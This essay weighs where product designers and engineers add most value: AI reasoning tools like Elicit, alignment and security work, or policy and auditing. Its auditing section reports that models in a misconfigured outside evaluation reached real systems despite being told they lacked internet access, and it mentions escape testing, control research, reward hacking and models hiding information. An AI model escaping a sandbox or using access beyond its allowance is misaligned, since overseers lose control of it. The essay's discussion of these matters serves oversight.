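The evidence is better for software engineers. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates which skills made mentors in different fields more likely to rank an applicant in summer 2026. Among mentors in control and oversight, who study how people can supervise AI systems and limit the harm from untrustworthy ones, software engineering was the strongest predictor of the five skills. An applicant one standard deviation better at it had about 1.6 times the odds of being ranked, with the other skills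 held equal. Soft skills came second, with almost the same effect.

Among mentors in interpretability, who study what happens inside a model, the same improvement in software skill raised an applicant's odds of being chosen by only about a tenth, while an equal improvement in mathematics more than tripled them. Among mentors who test models for dangerous abilities, the five skills together predicted choices poorly. Soft skills had the largest effect, which was negative, and machine-learning engineering had the largest positive effect.

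These estimates are rough. Each comes from about 330 applicants, of whom mentors ranked a small minority, and the analysis gives no margins of error. According to the commentary, mathematics counted strongly against applicants in control and oversight, but the analysis's own table shows a small positive effect. The contrast between control and interpretability is probably large enough to survive these problems. It is also what one would expect, because mentors in control often need someone to build a monitoring system and run it against a misbehaving model, which is closer to a product engineer's usual work than writing a proof is.

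### The 150 engineers

Anthropic has also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which might seem to refute the builders' case. In early April 2026, months before the company disclosed the break-ins, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company thought that its newest models had become valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers and that its staff were using AI agents on a scale its older controls couldn't handle.

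As a result, fewer accounts had permanent access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless someone had allowed it, and required internal services to verify one another before communicating. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

This is good evidence that product engineers can quickly become useful in security. It also shows that one leading developer thought a few months of their time was worth more there than on new features. The work of the 150 engineers contradicts any claim that people who make products can't help reduce the dangers of AI in other ways.

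But they don't show that product engineers had a comparative advantage in security. Anthropic also moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, which shows how urgent the work was but not which group was better at it. The engineers were also working on systems their own company had built, with colleagues who knew them, and had presumably passed a demanding selection to be hired. An engineer from a travel site might therefore take far longer to become useful.

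The work was only partly alignment. A cluster that blocks outgoing traffic limits what a disobedient model can do, which helps developers keep models within intended bounds. But securing the weights guards against human thieves, and privacy work protects customers, so counting all 150 as additions to alignment would overstate the total.

Anthropic also did not publish any measure of what the engineers achieved. It acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the July break-ins occurred. It compared security with new features in its own products, not with fact-checkers or forecasting systems. A product engineer at Anthropic gave up a few months of feature work, but an engineer who chooses security over a reasoning tool that nobody else would build may be giving up much more.

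Anthropic expects a continuing need for people outside research. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and many of them require work across departments. The safeguards goal is to prevent dangerous use of its models, both inside the company and through its "product surfaces", the apps and interfaces customers use. The engineers who build those surfaces already know how people use them and how some try to misuse them. For an engineer already at an AI company, moving to safeguards may be easier than retraining as a researcher or joining a start-up that makes reasoning tools.

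### Policy posts and the people who fill them

Policy work would require different things of the designer. Around 2023, 80,000 Hours listed six kinds of work in AI governance: government, research, work inside AI companies, advocacy, auditing and international coordination. It described several routes into government, including joining at a fairly junior level and winning promotion, and becoming an expert on a subject such as AI and moving between government, think tanks and companies. Some people join later because they are needed for an urgent project, but 80,000 Hours advised against planning on that.

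The junior route would suit a designer with ten years' experience poorly, because little of that experience would count towards seniority in a ministry. The expert's route is more open to builders who know something about AI. 80,000 Hours thought that an impressive AI-related credential, or almost any significant government job that touched on AI, might be enough to take someone quite far. That may have been because few officials knew much about AI in 2023. Building an ordinary app wouldn't obviously count as such a credential, though building a widely used AI product might.

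More recent requirements are similar. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS sought policy professionals who write well, know how government works and understand AI systems well enough to discuss them. It particularly wanted backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. Most product builders could meet the technical requirement, but few would know enough about government. Some national security jobs also require a clearance, which can exclude foreigners whatever their skills.

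To test this, 80,000 Hours suggests that people interested in policy research write a response to existing proposals and send it to people in the field for feedback. It recommends spending about a month or a little longer on this, and not continuing much beyond that without funding or real encouragement. The designer could do it in the evenings while she still works at the travel site. The feedback will probably discourage her about some of the work as well as about her own suitability, since several experts have told 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research might prove useless.

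Auditing is the part of policy that most needs engineers. Auditors check whether a company's AI systems and practices meet a rule or a promise. 80,000 Hours gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous abilities in early 2023, before their release. Other auditors might check how much computing power a developer has, how it protects its information or what data it trains on. Each of these checks needs software that collects and protects records and helps an inspector spot problems.

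Anthropic's July incidents show what happens when that software is poor. An outside evaluator mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models, which had been told they had no internet access, reached real systems. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run security tests in closed environments and to check the configuration before every test. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision before they begin, and monitor each run as it happens. Evaluators need competent infrastructure engineers to do this. An engineer who has spent years keeping payment systems isolated and monitored would have relevant experience, even without knowing AI policy.

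How many such jobs there will be depends largely on the law. In 2023 the companies were cooperating voluntarily, and 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in auditing. It thought governments might later make evaluations compulsory and rely on private auditors, because officials often lack the expertise or budget to do the work themselves. A law requiring independent audits would oblige companies to use auditors, but it would create more engineering jobs if auditors had to test the models than if they could just review documents. Builders considering this work can judge whether auditors will need software by reading what the law requires them to do.

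Builders could also make tools for officials and campaigners. Forethought's proposals include software for negotiating and verifying treaties. Making it would be product development that serves policy, so a builder wouldn't need to compete with lawyers and former officials for their jobs. She would still need one of them to explain how a negotiation runs, or she might build something that no delegation could use.

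### Which builders the premise fits

The claim that builders would add little to alignment or policy is least convincing for engineers who work on infrastructure, security or monitoring. Their ordinary skills are useful in safeguards, training systems and auditing, and mentors in control research reward them. Suppose such an engineer could do 8 units of work on reasoning tools in a year or 4 on alignment, again with invented numbers. He should choose alignment whenever a unit of it is worth more than 2 units of tool work, whereas the designer should do so only above 5. Advocates who urge all product builders towards reasoning tools are therefore right about the engineer only if alignment's value is well below the designer's threshold.

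An engineer who mostly builds web pages might learn security work faster than the designer could. But the Anthropic engineers learned it when the company already employed them, so his chances in open competition are harder to judge. The MATS marking scheme suggests that a good software record alone wouldn't make him a strong candidate for research.

What product managers could do depends on their technical background. Those who can read research and have managed engineers fit the description of an amplifier, the type growing organisations have said they want most. Such people are scarce, so a good one might also be hard to replace. Product managers without that background would probably end up applying for operations jobs, where MATS had dozens of applicants for each person it hired.

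Founders can also create jobs in the field instead of competing for them. MATS reports that around 10% of its former fellows have helped to start AI safety organisations or research teams, and it added a track for founding and field-building in autumn 2026. Kidd names half a dozen AI security companies that attracted venture capital in a single year, so some of this work can pay for itself. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, as he founded an organisation that trains people for the field, and critics of his essay doubt that founders will choose useful projects unless they understand the research well. Even so, founders have already contributed to alignment by starting some of its organisations.

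The premise fits designers best. MATS gives applicants no credit for design, Anthropic's account of its reassignment mentions engineers and researchers, and policy jobs ask for writing and knowledge of government. The travel-site designer's estimate of 2 units is therefore reasonable for the jobs she is likely to find advertised, but it may be much too low for a job that few employers advertise. If a laboratory asked her to rebuild the screens reviewers use to judge suspicious environments, and her work stopped them from dismissing even a few serious faults, she might contribute more than many of the researchers chosen for fellowships over her. She would first have to learn what reward hacking looks like, and then persuade the laboratory that it had partly a design problem.

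## What product skill adds to a reasoning tool

The designer might have to persuade a laboratory that its review screens were a design problem, while a team making a fact-checker for the public would already know it needed a designer. She therefore seems more likely to get to do her 10 units of tool work in a year than her 2 units of alignment work. But a tool can fail for reasons no designer controls. Its makers have to find people who need it, design it, write the software, check that its answers are true and get people to rely on it. A builder's skill matters much more at some of these stages than at others.

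Elicit is a good case study because Ought publicly explained many of its choices as it made them, and the product is still on sale.

### Choosing users and designing for them

In 2022 a reader asked whether better literature search might make people more biased by helping them find support for what they already believed. James Brady, answering for Ought, distinguished people who want one-sided evidence from people who end up with it by accident because careful reasoning is slow and difficult. To help the second group, Elicit searched for papers that reached a different conclusion and offered them as possible critiques. It also didn't rank papers higher for being cited often. Ought began with professional researchers, and Brady thought they were a fairly safe first group because they care a lot about reasoning correctly.

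This was a sensible product decision, because careful users probably notice mistakes and complain about them. It also meant Elicit first served the people who needed its help least. Builders know how to find out who wants a tool and will keep using it, and a team without that skill can easily make something nobody wants. But the skill doesn't tell them whose judgement matters most to the dangers of AI. For example, a team that wants to help ministers decide whether to license a model could learn very little about them by studying ten thousand biologists.

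Ought's strongest claim for builders concerns the design stage. Its 2022 essay, *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders*, describes interface design as an alignment problem and lists the choices that Elicit's product managers faced. Besides choosing between short answers and visible reasoning, they had to choose between familiar screens that people could use at once and new ways of working that might suit language models better in the long run. They also had to decide whether to give people a quick answer or help them think carefully through a complex task, and whether to work around the weaknesses of current models, which made Elicit useful immediately, or build features that would improve as the models did.

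In all four choices, one option pleases users sooner. A product manager who has spent years trying to increase sign-ups would probably lean towards the short answer on the familiar screen. Ought suspected that its lasting value might lie in helping people reason. It thought that building too many "crowd-pleasing widgets" would bring it no closer to proving that its approach was safer, and that too much research would produce something theoretically interesting that nobody used. So ordinary product skill is valuable here only if the builder will sometimes accept fewer users in return for better reasoning.

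One reader suggested that design might change the results of alignment research. In experiments on debate, AI systems argue about a question and a person judges the answer. Some of these experiments had disappointed researchers, and the reader wondered how much of the failure came from the method and how much from choices about how people interacted with the models. Finding out would require rerunning the experiments with better interfaces, which would be a well-defined project for a designer and a researcher to share.

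### Software that shows its steps

Elicit's engineering was based on factored cognition, which means dividing a hard question into small ones that a person could check. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for instance, the system would work through whether the participants knew which treatment they had received, then whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mentioned placebos. A question about a single paragraph was fairly easy for a model to answer, and the model could point to the phrases that supported its answer.

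In 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer, open-source software for building and inspecting such chains of questions. Engineers had to record each step without getting in the way of the person writing the chain. They also had to display the result, which could be a huge, irregular graph with a lot of information at each node. According to Ought, the job needed good computer science but no machine learning experience.

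Ought also needed a layer of software between Elicit and the models it used, several of which came from other companies. The layer would switch to another model when one failed, compare models on real questions, and store each task with its result. Ought wanted these records for Iterated Distillation and Amplification, an alignment proposal in which developers build a slow, careful system from many small steps, train a faster model to imitate its results, and then use that model inside the next careful system. Ought thought that after a thousand or a hundred thousand examples, it could replace an expensive chain of questions with a model trained on the records. By this reasoning, an engineer who kept the service running was also helping with alignment.

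A commenter on the essay objected that engineers and product managers help only if there is a safety theory worth scaling up. Otherwise, a researcher with a few support staff might achieve almost as much. The objection is sound, and it limits what Ought's examples show. If factored cognition is a poor route to safe AI, displaying its steps well contributes little to alignment, though it may still help someone read papers.

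Ought's staff came close to conceding this when a reader asked why they didn't work on alignment directly. They answered that their research and their product fitted unusually well, because both depended on reasoning steps that people could endorse. They doubted they would be making a product if they were studying how to get a model to reveal what it knows. They also said that as a team "we just like building things", and that a product gave them quicker feedback. The designer's critics would recognise the liking for building things as the convenient preference they suspect her of having. Ought's argument about fit doesn't depend on that preference, but the argument covers only Ought's own line of research.

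Another reader objected that an AI system able to plan its way through vague, complicated problems was exactly what people feared. The staff replied that the danger comes from having such abilities without knowing how to direct them. Developers usually train a whole system on whether its final answers look good, so they can't tell whether it is aligned or only appears to be. Ought planned to use smaller models for separate steps and avoid training them all together, which would give each one less opportunity to hide information. The reader worried that the small models might be misaligned, or that the combined system might still pursue unintended goals. The staff expected to reduce these risks but not eliminate them, and admitted that they couldn't avoid end-to-end training completely. Whether they were right is a question for alignment researchers, and skill at designing interfaces doesn't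 help much in answering it.

Some tools are limited by something other than engineering. Ought had earlier built Ergo, a software library that helped forecasters combine statistical models with their own judgement. Ought stopped work on it after concluding that good forecasts mostly needed more careful research and reasoning, which better forecasting software didn't supply. The staff still offered a few hours' advice to anyone whose successor to Ergo showed early promise, such as five regular users.

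At other times the model limits what the tool can do. Ought wanted Elicit to summarise several papers in a sentence or two, but the largest model it could use invented facts and credited findings to the wrong papers. The team found a way round this by making the model reason in steps, and planned to release the feature within weeks. Good engineers can therefore get more out of a model that can almost do a task. Forethought thinks development effort has since become the larger limit, which suggests there is now more of this work to do.

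### Whether the answers are true

A reasoning tool is worth having only if people who use it are right more often. A simple way to put this is

benefit = questions answered × (share right with the tool − share right without it).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would get 70% of 1,000 questions right by themselves. If they follow a tool that is right 80% of the time, they get 100 more right, and a designer who doubles the tool's use raises the gain to 200. If the tool is right only 65% of the time and people still follow it, they get 50 fewer right, and doubling its use doubles the harm. Whether the designer's work does good therefore depends on the tool's accuracy, which she may have had no part in.

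Designers' best reply is that a good interface can itself raise the share of right answers. Suppose the tool is right about 650 of the 1,000 questions and shows the supporting passage beside each answer, so that users catch and correct 200 of its 350 mistakes. Users now end up with 850 right answers, and a harmful tool has become useful without any change to the model. Ought's claim about interfaces is most convincing in this sense. But the gain depends on people reading the passages, and many of them use the tool to save time. Designers can make checking easier and measure how often users do it, but sometimes users will still hardly ever check.

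The usual signs of a successful product don't measure whether its answers are true. In 2022 a reader asked how Ought checked the data that Elicit took from papers, such as the number of participants, which could easily be wrong without anyone knowing. The staff said that users could rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, that contractors ran evaluations and that Ought tested Elicit in its own research. User ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but users can only mark down the mistakes they notice, and the most harmful mistakes are the ones they believe.

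Elicit's later checks depended less on users. In October 2023 it posted about an automated method for catching invented claims in summaries of abstracts, and in July 2024 about a system in which language models grade other models' answers. In May 2026 it published results on 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Elicit claimed to find 95% of the relevant studies, and reported scores of 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full papers and 96% for extracting data.

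These figures are impressive, but a company testing its own product has reasons to choose a flattering test. Errors at successive steps also accumulate. If all four percentages measured how much correct material survived each step, and the errors were independent, about 88% of it would reach the end. More importantly, Elicit could run this test because Cochrane's reviewers had already decided which studies mattered and what those studies reported, which gave Elicit answers to check against.

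Most questions that make people want reasoning tools have no such key. Nobody can look up whether a new AI law will backfire, and by the time the answer is known the tool will have changed. Elicit has run into this problem. Another post from May 2026, "Planning is unsolved", asks why models that keep getting better at long tasks don't help much with planning the clinical development of a drug. To test a tool on questions like these, a team needs subject experts and someone who can compare uncertain judgements fairly. An engineer can help by building the testing system and running it every night. But deciding what counts as a good answer is harder, and a career in travel bookings teaches very little about it.

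Even the accuracy that builders can measure may come from the model they buy access to. In December 2025 Elicit reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat models from Google and OpenAI at extracting data and writing reports, with fewer invented claims. Elicit contributed the test it used to choose between them. A rival without such a test could have bought access to the same model but might not have known it was better.

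### Getting people to rely on it

Elicit grew by word of mouth in its early years, so product skill probably mattered a good deal in getting researchers to adopt it. Users said it saved them an hour or two a week. However, a fact-checker for the public also has to win people's trust, which wasn't much of a problem for Elicit. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models behind such tools not to be subtly biased. Someone speaking for the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship agreed that trust mattered, expected to fix some problems along the way by changing models or instructions, and suggested testing whether a model reasons honestly and without bias.

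The reader thought such tests important but worried more that half the people the tools needed to reach would think them biased to the left and the other half to the right, even if the tools were perfectly fair. The reader proposed a separate language model for all these projects, with all its training data open to inspection. A designer could help people understand the test results but couldn't make a hostile user accept the people who ran the tests. For that, the tool might need a respected sponsor or a record of being right when that was unpopular.

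Institutions also have requirements beyond an attractive product. Elicit obtained an independent certification of its security controls in October 2025 and later adapted its reviews to PRISMA, the standard medical researchers follow when reporting systematic reviews. Engineers do much of this work, which takes more patience than flair. A government department would probably ask for something similar before evaluating a reasoning tool's interface.

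### What became of Ought

A year after urging builders to join AI safety, Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company and transferred most of its staff there, according to a statement from its board (Ought, 2023). The new company was a public benefit corporation, a business that can pay its investors but also commits to a public purpose. Three board members with no financial conflict, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision with advice from lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought kept a share in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

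Ought's board thought selling Elicit was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, because Elicit could then raise money and grow. Elicit did both, according to its own figures and those Ought gave before the sale.

| Date | People using Elicit each month | Funding announced |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | about 10,000 | none; Ought was a non-profit |
| September 2023 | over 200,000 | $9 million |
| February 2025 | over 400,000 | $22 million, at a valuation of $100 million |

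Elicit's backers in 2023 included Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Venture capital firms led both rounds. The only user figure for 2026 comes from Simplify, a jobs site, which reports that Elicit claims 5 million users. That figure seems to count everyone who has ever signed up, and the site also gives the wrong year for the 400,000 figure, so it is not very reliable.

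Growth of this kind is good evidence that the team could make software people wanted, but weaker evidence that the software improved their reasoning. Ought's staff had said in 2022 that they would probably run something like a randomised trial at some point, comparing researchers who used Elicit with researchers who didn't. Such a trial could have shown whether Elicit's users reached better conclusions, which user numbers can't show.

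*Ought's theory of change* gives two measures of success for Elicit, and whether the safety purpose lasted depends on which one is meant. The first is that Elicit greatly increases the amount of good reasoning in the world, for experts and for people without the time or training to reason well alone. The second is that people learn from Elicit how to build safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, by supervising a system's steps instead of only its results.

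Elicit still aims to improve reasoning, but for a narrower group than Ought described. When it raised money in 2025, it warned that AI might transform the economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the means to deal with the change. It promised to expand beyond academic research into many kinds of decisions. By April 2026 it had held more than 500 conversations with large pharmaceutical companies and outside advisers. The company now concentrates on the life sciences, according to *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, Foresight Institute's profile of its chief executive. Helping drug companies weigh evidence better may well help patients, but it isn't obvious how it would help anyone avoid an AI catastrophe.

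The alignment aim has survived mainly in the product's design and in the founders' arguments. In October 2023 Elicit described its contributions to AI safety as better reasoning and process supervision. In early 2024 it argued for "alignment windfalls", cases where a safer system also makes money immediately. The founders were still defending process supervision and readable reasoning in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Radically Better Reasoning*, so it would be unfair to say they simply forgot about safety. But Ought had hoped that others would copy its approach out of self-interest, and Elicit's revenue and popularity don't show that other developers have done so.

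The designer's job at a successful reasoning company may therefore drift away from the reason she took it. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because each paying customer gives the company a reason to build the next feature for similar customers.

### The 2025 fellowship

The Future of Life Foundation tried to produce many more early-stage projects. Its fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025, with an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and guidance from people in related fields. The foundation described it as between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. The job advertisement, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers to apply from anywhere. In its announcement, the foundation said it hoped some projects would grow into new organisations and offered to help launch them.

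Secondary accounts report 30 fellows and more than 25 projects, but the foundation's announcement and advertisement came too early to confirm those figures. The person who answered Forethought's readers said that several of the projects were continuing, in several cases with the foundation's support, and that the foundation hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships. Having several projects continue is a respectable result for twelve weeks, but it doesn't show how many people use the tools, because grants can keep a project going for a long time without users.

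Twelve weeks is enough for a good team to sketch a tool, build a prototype and show it to funders, but hardly enough to find out whether the tool helps people be right more often or whether they still use it a year later. In 2022, a reader asking Ought about Elicit said he was "deeply suspicious of demos", since several companies had promised AI help for researchers before. Ought could answer that Elicit was a working product with thousands of regular users. Most of the fellows could not have said the same on their last day, and funders who judged them by their presentations would have been judging skills that builders already have in plenty.

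### Founders without a market to correct them

The designer may have to start a project or join someone else's. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd argued that AI safety undervalues founders. A critic replied that safety projects lack market feedback, so they need leaders with their own strategic understanding of the problem.

Elicit's history partly supports Kidd's view. Factored cognition was only a research idea until somebody hired engineers, found users and raised money, and the designers and product managers who later worked on it depended on that work. People who can start an organisation therefore contribute more to the field than their own output suggests.

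Reasoning tools also get more market feedback than most safety work does. Elicit's staff agreed in 2022 that payment was one of the best signs of value, and a drug company that relies on a false summary has a strong reason to stop paying. This feedback can keep a tool accurate for its buyers, but founders can't use it to judge whether they chose the right buyers. Elicit's customers can complain that its reports on clinical trials are too slow, but they won't complain that the company isn't helping AI treaty negotiators make better judgements.

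So the critic's point applies to profitable reasoning tools as well. But understanding the problem strategically doesn't fully solve it. Elicit's founders came from alignment research and could explain in detail why they thought their product mattered to it. They still ended up focusing on the life sciences, which may have been the only way to pay for the rest of their work.

The critic worries most about a free fact-checker for voters. Its founders would have no sales to learn from, and its popularity could mislead them, since people may prefer a tool that agrees with them. If the designer founded such a project, she would need a partner who could say in advance what evidence would persuade them to stop, and who would hold her to it even if the number of users was still rising. Someone with experience running studies would be a better choice than another designer.

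### If companies will build it anyway

Elicit's history partly supports the objection that companies will build reasoning tools anyway. Investors put $31 million into it across two rounds, and by March 2025 the company was comparing its reports with those of rival "deep research" tools. If its idealistic team hadn't built it, researchers would probably still have had an AI system to search papers for them.

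80,000 Hours replies that timing matters and that the market leaves unprofitable gaps unfilled. The designer's three-month lead over a company was worth 2.5 units when every month's use counted equally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government will make an important decision about AI at some unknown moment in the next two years, and that a good tool would be worth 40 units if officials used it then. The decision has a one in eight chance of falling within her three months, so her lead is worth another 5 units on average, or 7.5 in total. If there is only a one in ten chance that officials would use her tool, the extra value falls to half a unit and the total to 3. The timing argument is therefore much stronger for a tool that decision makers already rely on than for one they have never heard of.

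A stronger argument is that companies leave gaps, since they have little reason to serve people who can't pay much or to spend months testing answers that no customer can check. Ought also wanted companies to copy its work. If they copied its visible reasoning along with its search box, the early team would have changed what the whole industry built, and the tools that would have appeared without it would have been worse. This argument supports working on features that rivals would leave out, but not on those they all already plan.

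A comment on one of Forethought's articles objects more directly to the designers' case, arguing that the AI safety community has no comparative advantage in interfaces. This is probably true of the community. The software industry employs far more designers, and people who have spent years thinking about AI risk give up more valuable work when they design interfaces. The community's members would do better to write the tests and choose the questions.

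The designer from the travel site, however, is not a typical member of the community. She is an industry designer who happens to be worried about AI, and by moving she would give up work on hotel listings rather than research. Her comparative advantage could easily lie in interfaces even if the community's doesn't. But the comment does give a reason to doubt that she is hard to replace. If a reasoning project can hire an ordinary design firm that knows nothing about AI risk and get screens as good as hers, then it needs money, and she might help it just as much by keeping her job and paying the firm.

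## Whether the edge survives AI that writes software

A reasoning project may not even need a design firm if it can describe the screens it wants to an AI system and get working software back. People who have never designed anything could then do some of the designer's 10 units of tool work, which would make her easier to replace. How much easier depends on what work a reasoning tool still needs once AI can write the software.

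### What becomes scarce next

Forethought tries to answer this in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, starting from its view that development effort has replaced model quality as the main limit on these tools. It then argues that AI systems will do more and more of the development, including product design, engineering, planning experiments and deciding what to build, so an organisation with a large computing budget could make strong tools quickly. The tools would then be limited by computing power, people's willingness to adopt and trust them, and ways of checking whether their answers are true.

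Forethought thinks this holds even if AI only makes human developers much more productive, though the main obstacle will differ from tool to tool. It bases this view on reasoning about the near future and gives no data.

Builders can't help with computing power, which funders can buy. They can do more about adoption, since finding out what people need and getting them to keep using a product is ordinary product work. Trust is harder for them to build. Forethought wants tools that outsiders can inspect, with records that could settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Engineers can build those records and designers can make them readable, but people who distrust the inspectors may ignore the records.

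Tools for checking truth depend heavily on human judgement, either in the examples they are trained on or in the choices developers make while building them. As AI does more of the other work, that judgement becomes a larger share of the cost of building them. Forethought therefore suggests gathering it early. A team could collect many people's views on what a wise decision looks like, or record researchers' internal discussions so that a later AI system can learn to do similar research. Extra AI labour may not speed this up much, because people still have to supply the judgements at human speed. A builder could make the collection system and persuade busy people to use it, but she would need experts to tell her whose judgements were worth collecting.

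### Two studies of AI-assisted programming

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in pull requests, batches of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

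The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase that includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using it with how output changed among developers whose use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The company was also close to an ideal case, with no limit on what its staff could spend on AI.

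Checking did not keep pace. By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers came to cover about 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the share of changes undone is a coarse test, and it would be coarser still for a reasoning tool. If a change made a fact-checker stop consulting one of its sources, the tool wouldn't crash, so its makers might never notice the change.

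*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the code further, to publication and use. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches people who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Commits, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work, rose by 180% with all the tools together. The number of projects rose by 50%, and releases, the versions that developers publish, by 30%. The releases figure leaves out agents that work unsupervised, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

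Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by treating software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human work. They fitted a formula to the results for early tools that only suggested lines of code:

multiple at the next stage = (0.75 ÷ A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where A is the multiple at the stage before. These tools multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files changed, and the researchers observed 1.51. If A were infinite, the answer would still be only 1.59, because the people at the next stage would be doing no more than before. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it to only five data points. AI could also take over the later stages, and their results suggest that newer agents have started to.

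Their last test was whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either.

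So code is no longer scarce, at least for ordinary apps. The study doesn't show whether the new apps are poor or whether people don't find them. If the apps are poor, a designer could help by watching people use them and fixing what goes wrong. If people don't find them, a reasoning project may gain more from a newspaper or ministry that offers the tool to its readers or staff. The study also leaves out software that companies buy or make for their own use, so it is weak evidence about a tool for officials. A year may also be too short for people to find the good apps.

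In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises employers to make teams smaller and put more resources into the later stages. If reasoning projects follow this advice, they will need fewer people to write software, and the builders they keep will spend more time on testing and users.

### The designer's sum again

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the designer's output of tool work from 10 units a year to 15, and that of someone with no design training from 0 to 12. The designer produces more than before, but if the other person would build the tool without her, she adds only 3 units. For the last column, suppose she could instead do 2 units of alignment work in a post that would otherwise stay empty.

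| Situation | Her output | Replacement's output | Net contribution | Value ratio above which she should choose alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, nobody else builds the tool | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| With AI, nobody else builds the tool | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| With AI, a non-designer builds the tool | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |

AI has therefore made reasoning tools a better choice for her if nobody else would step in, but a much worse one if somebody would. If the chance that somebody would is p, she adds 15 − 12p units on average, which is more than her old 10 when p is below about 42%. The rush of new apps suggests that somebody will build almost anything with an obvious market. A tool for treaty negotiators has few potential customers, and it takes time to learn what they need, so p is probably lower there.

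Even if a non-designer would otherwise do the job, they may have more valuable work to do. If they are an economist whose research is worth 5 units a year, and the designer's arrival lets them return to it, she adds 8 units instead of 3.

The 12 is the most doubtful number. The two programming studies don't measure design, and Demirer and colleagues excluded tools marketed to people who can't program. Their results for programmers can support either side. Among people who adopted interactive AI agents, the least active quarter increased their commits by 217% and the most active by 62%. But the least active had averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7. On those averages, the gap grew from about 20 commits a week to about 32. The company's managers also gained proportionally more than its engineers, probably because many had written little code before.

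A non-designer may reach 12 units on a simple product whose users can tell at once whether it works. With a reasoning tool, an attractive screen may hide the passage a user ought to check, and someone without design training may not notice the problem. If the non-designer could reach only 6 units on such a tool, the designer would add 9, nearly as much as before.

Whether a builder's advantage lasts also depends on why AI's effect grows over time. In a study by He and colleagues, developers gained more from AI as they built up experience with it, though the study couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These users' gains rose sharply when a much better model came out, so the researchers mostly credit the models. A builder who uses these tools every day can stay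 ahead of a newcomer if practice matters most, but if the models matter most, the newcomer gets the same improvement on the day of release.

### Alignment work is changing too

AI systems have also begun to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one kind of misbehaviour at a time to fix, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on several public tests. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another test that the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

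For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

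The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that on problems like these the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to guide them, and they probably wouldn't need the designer either. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

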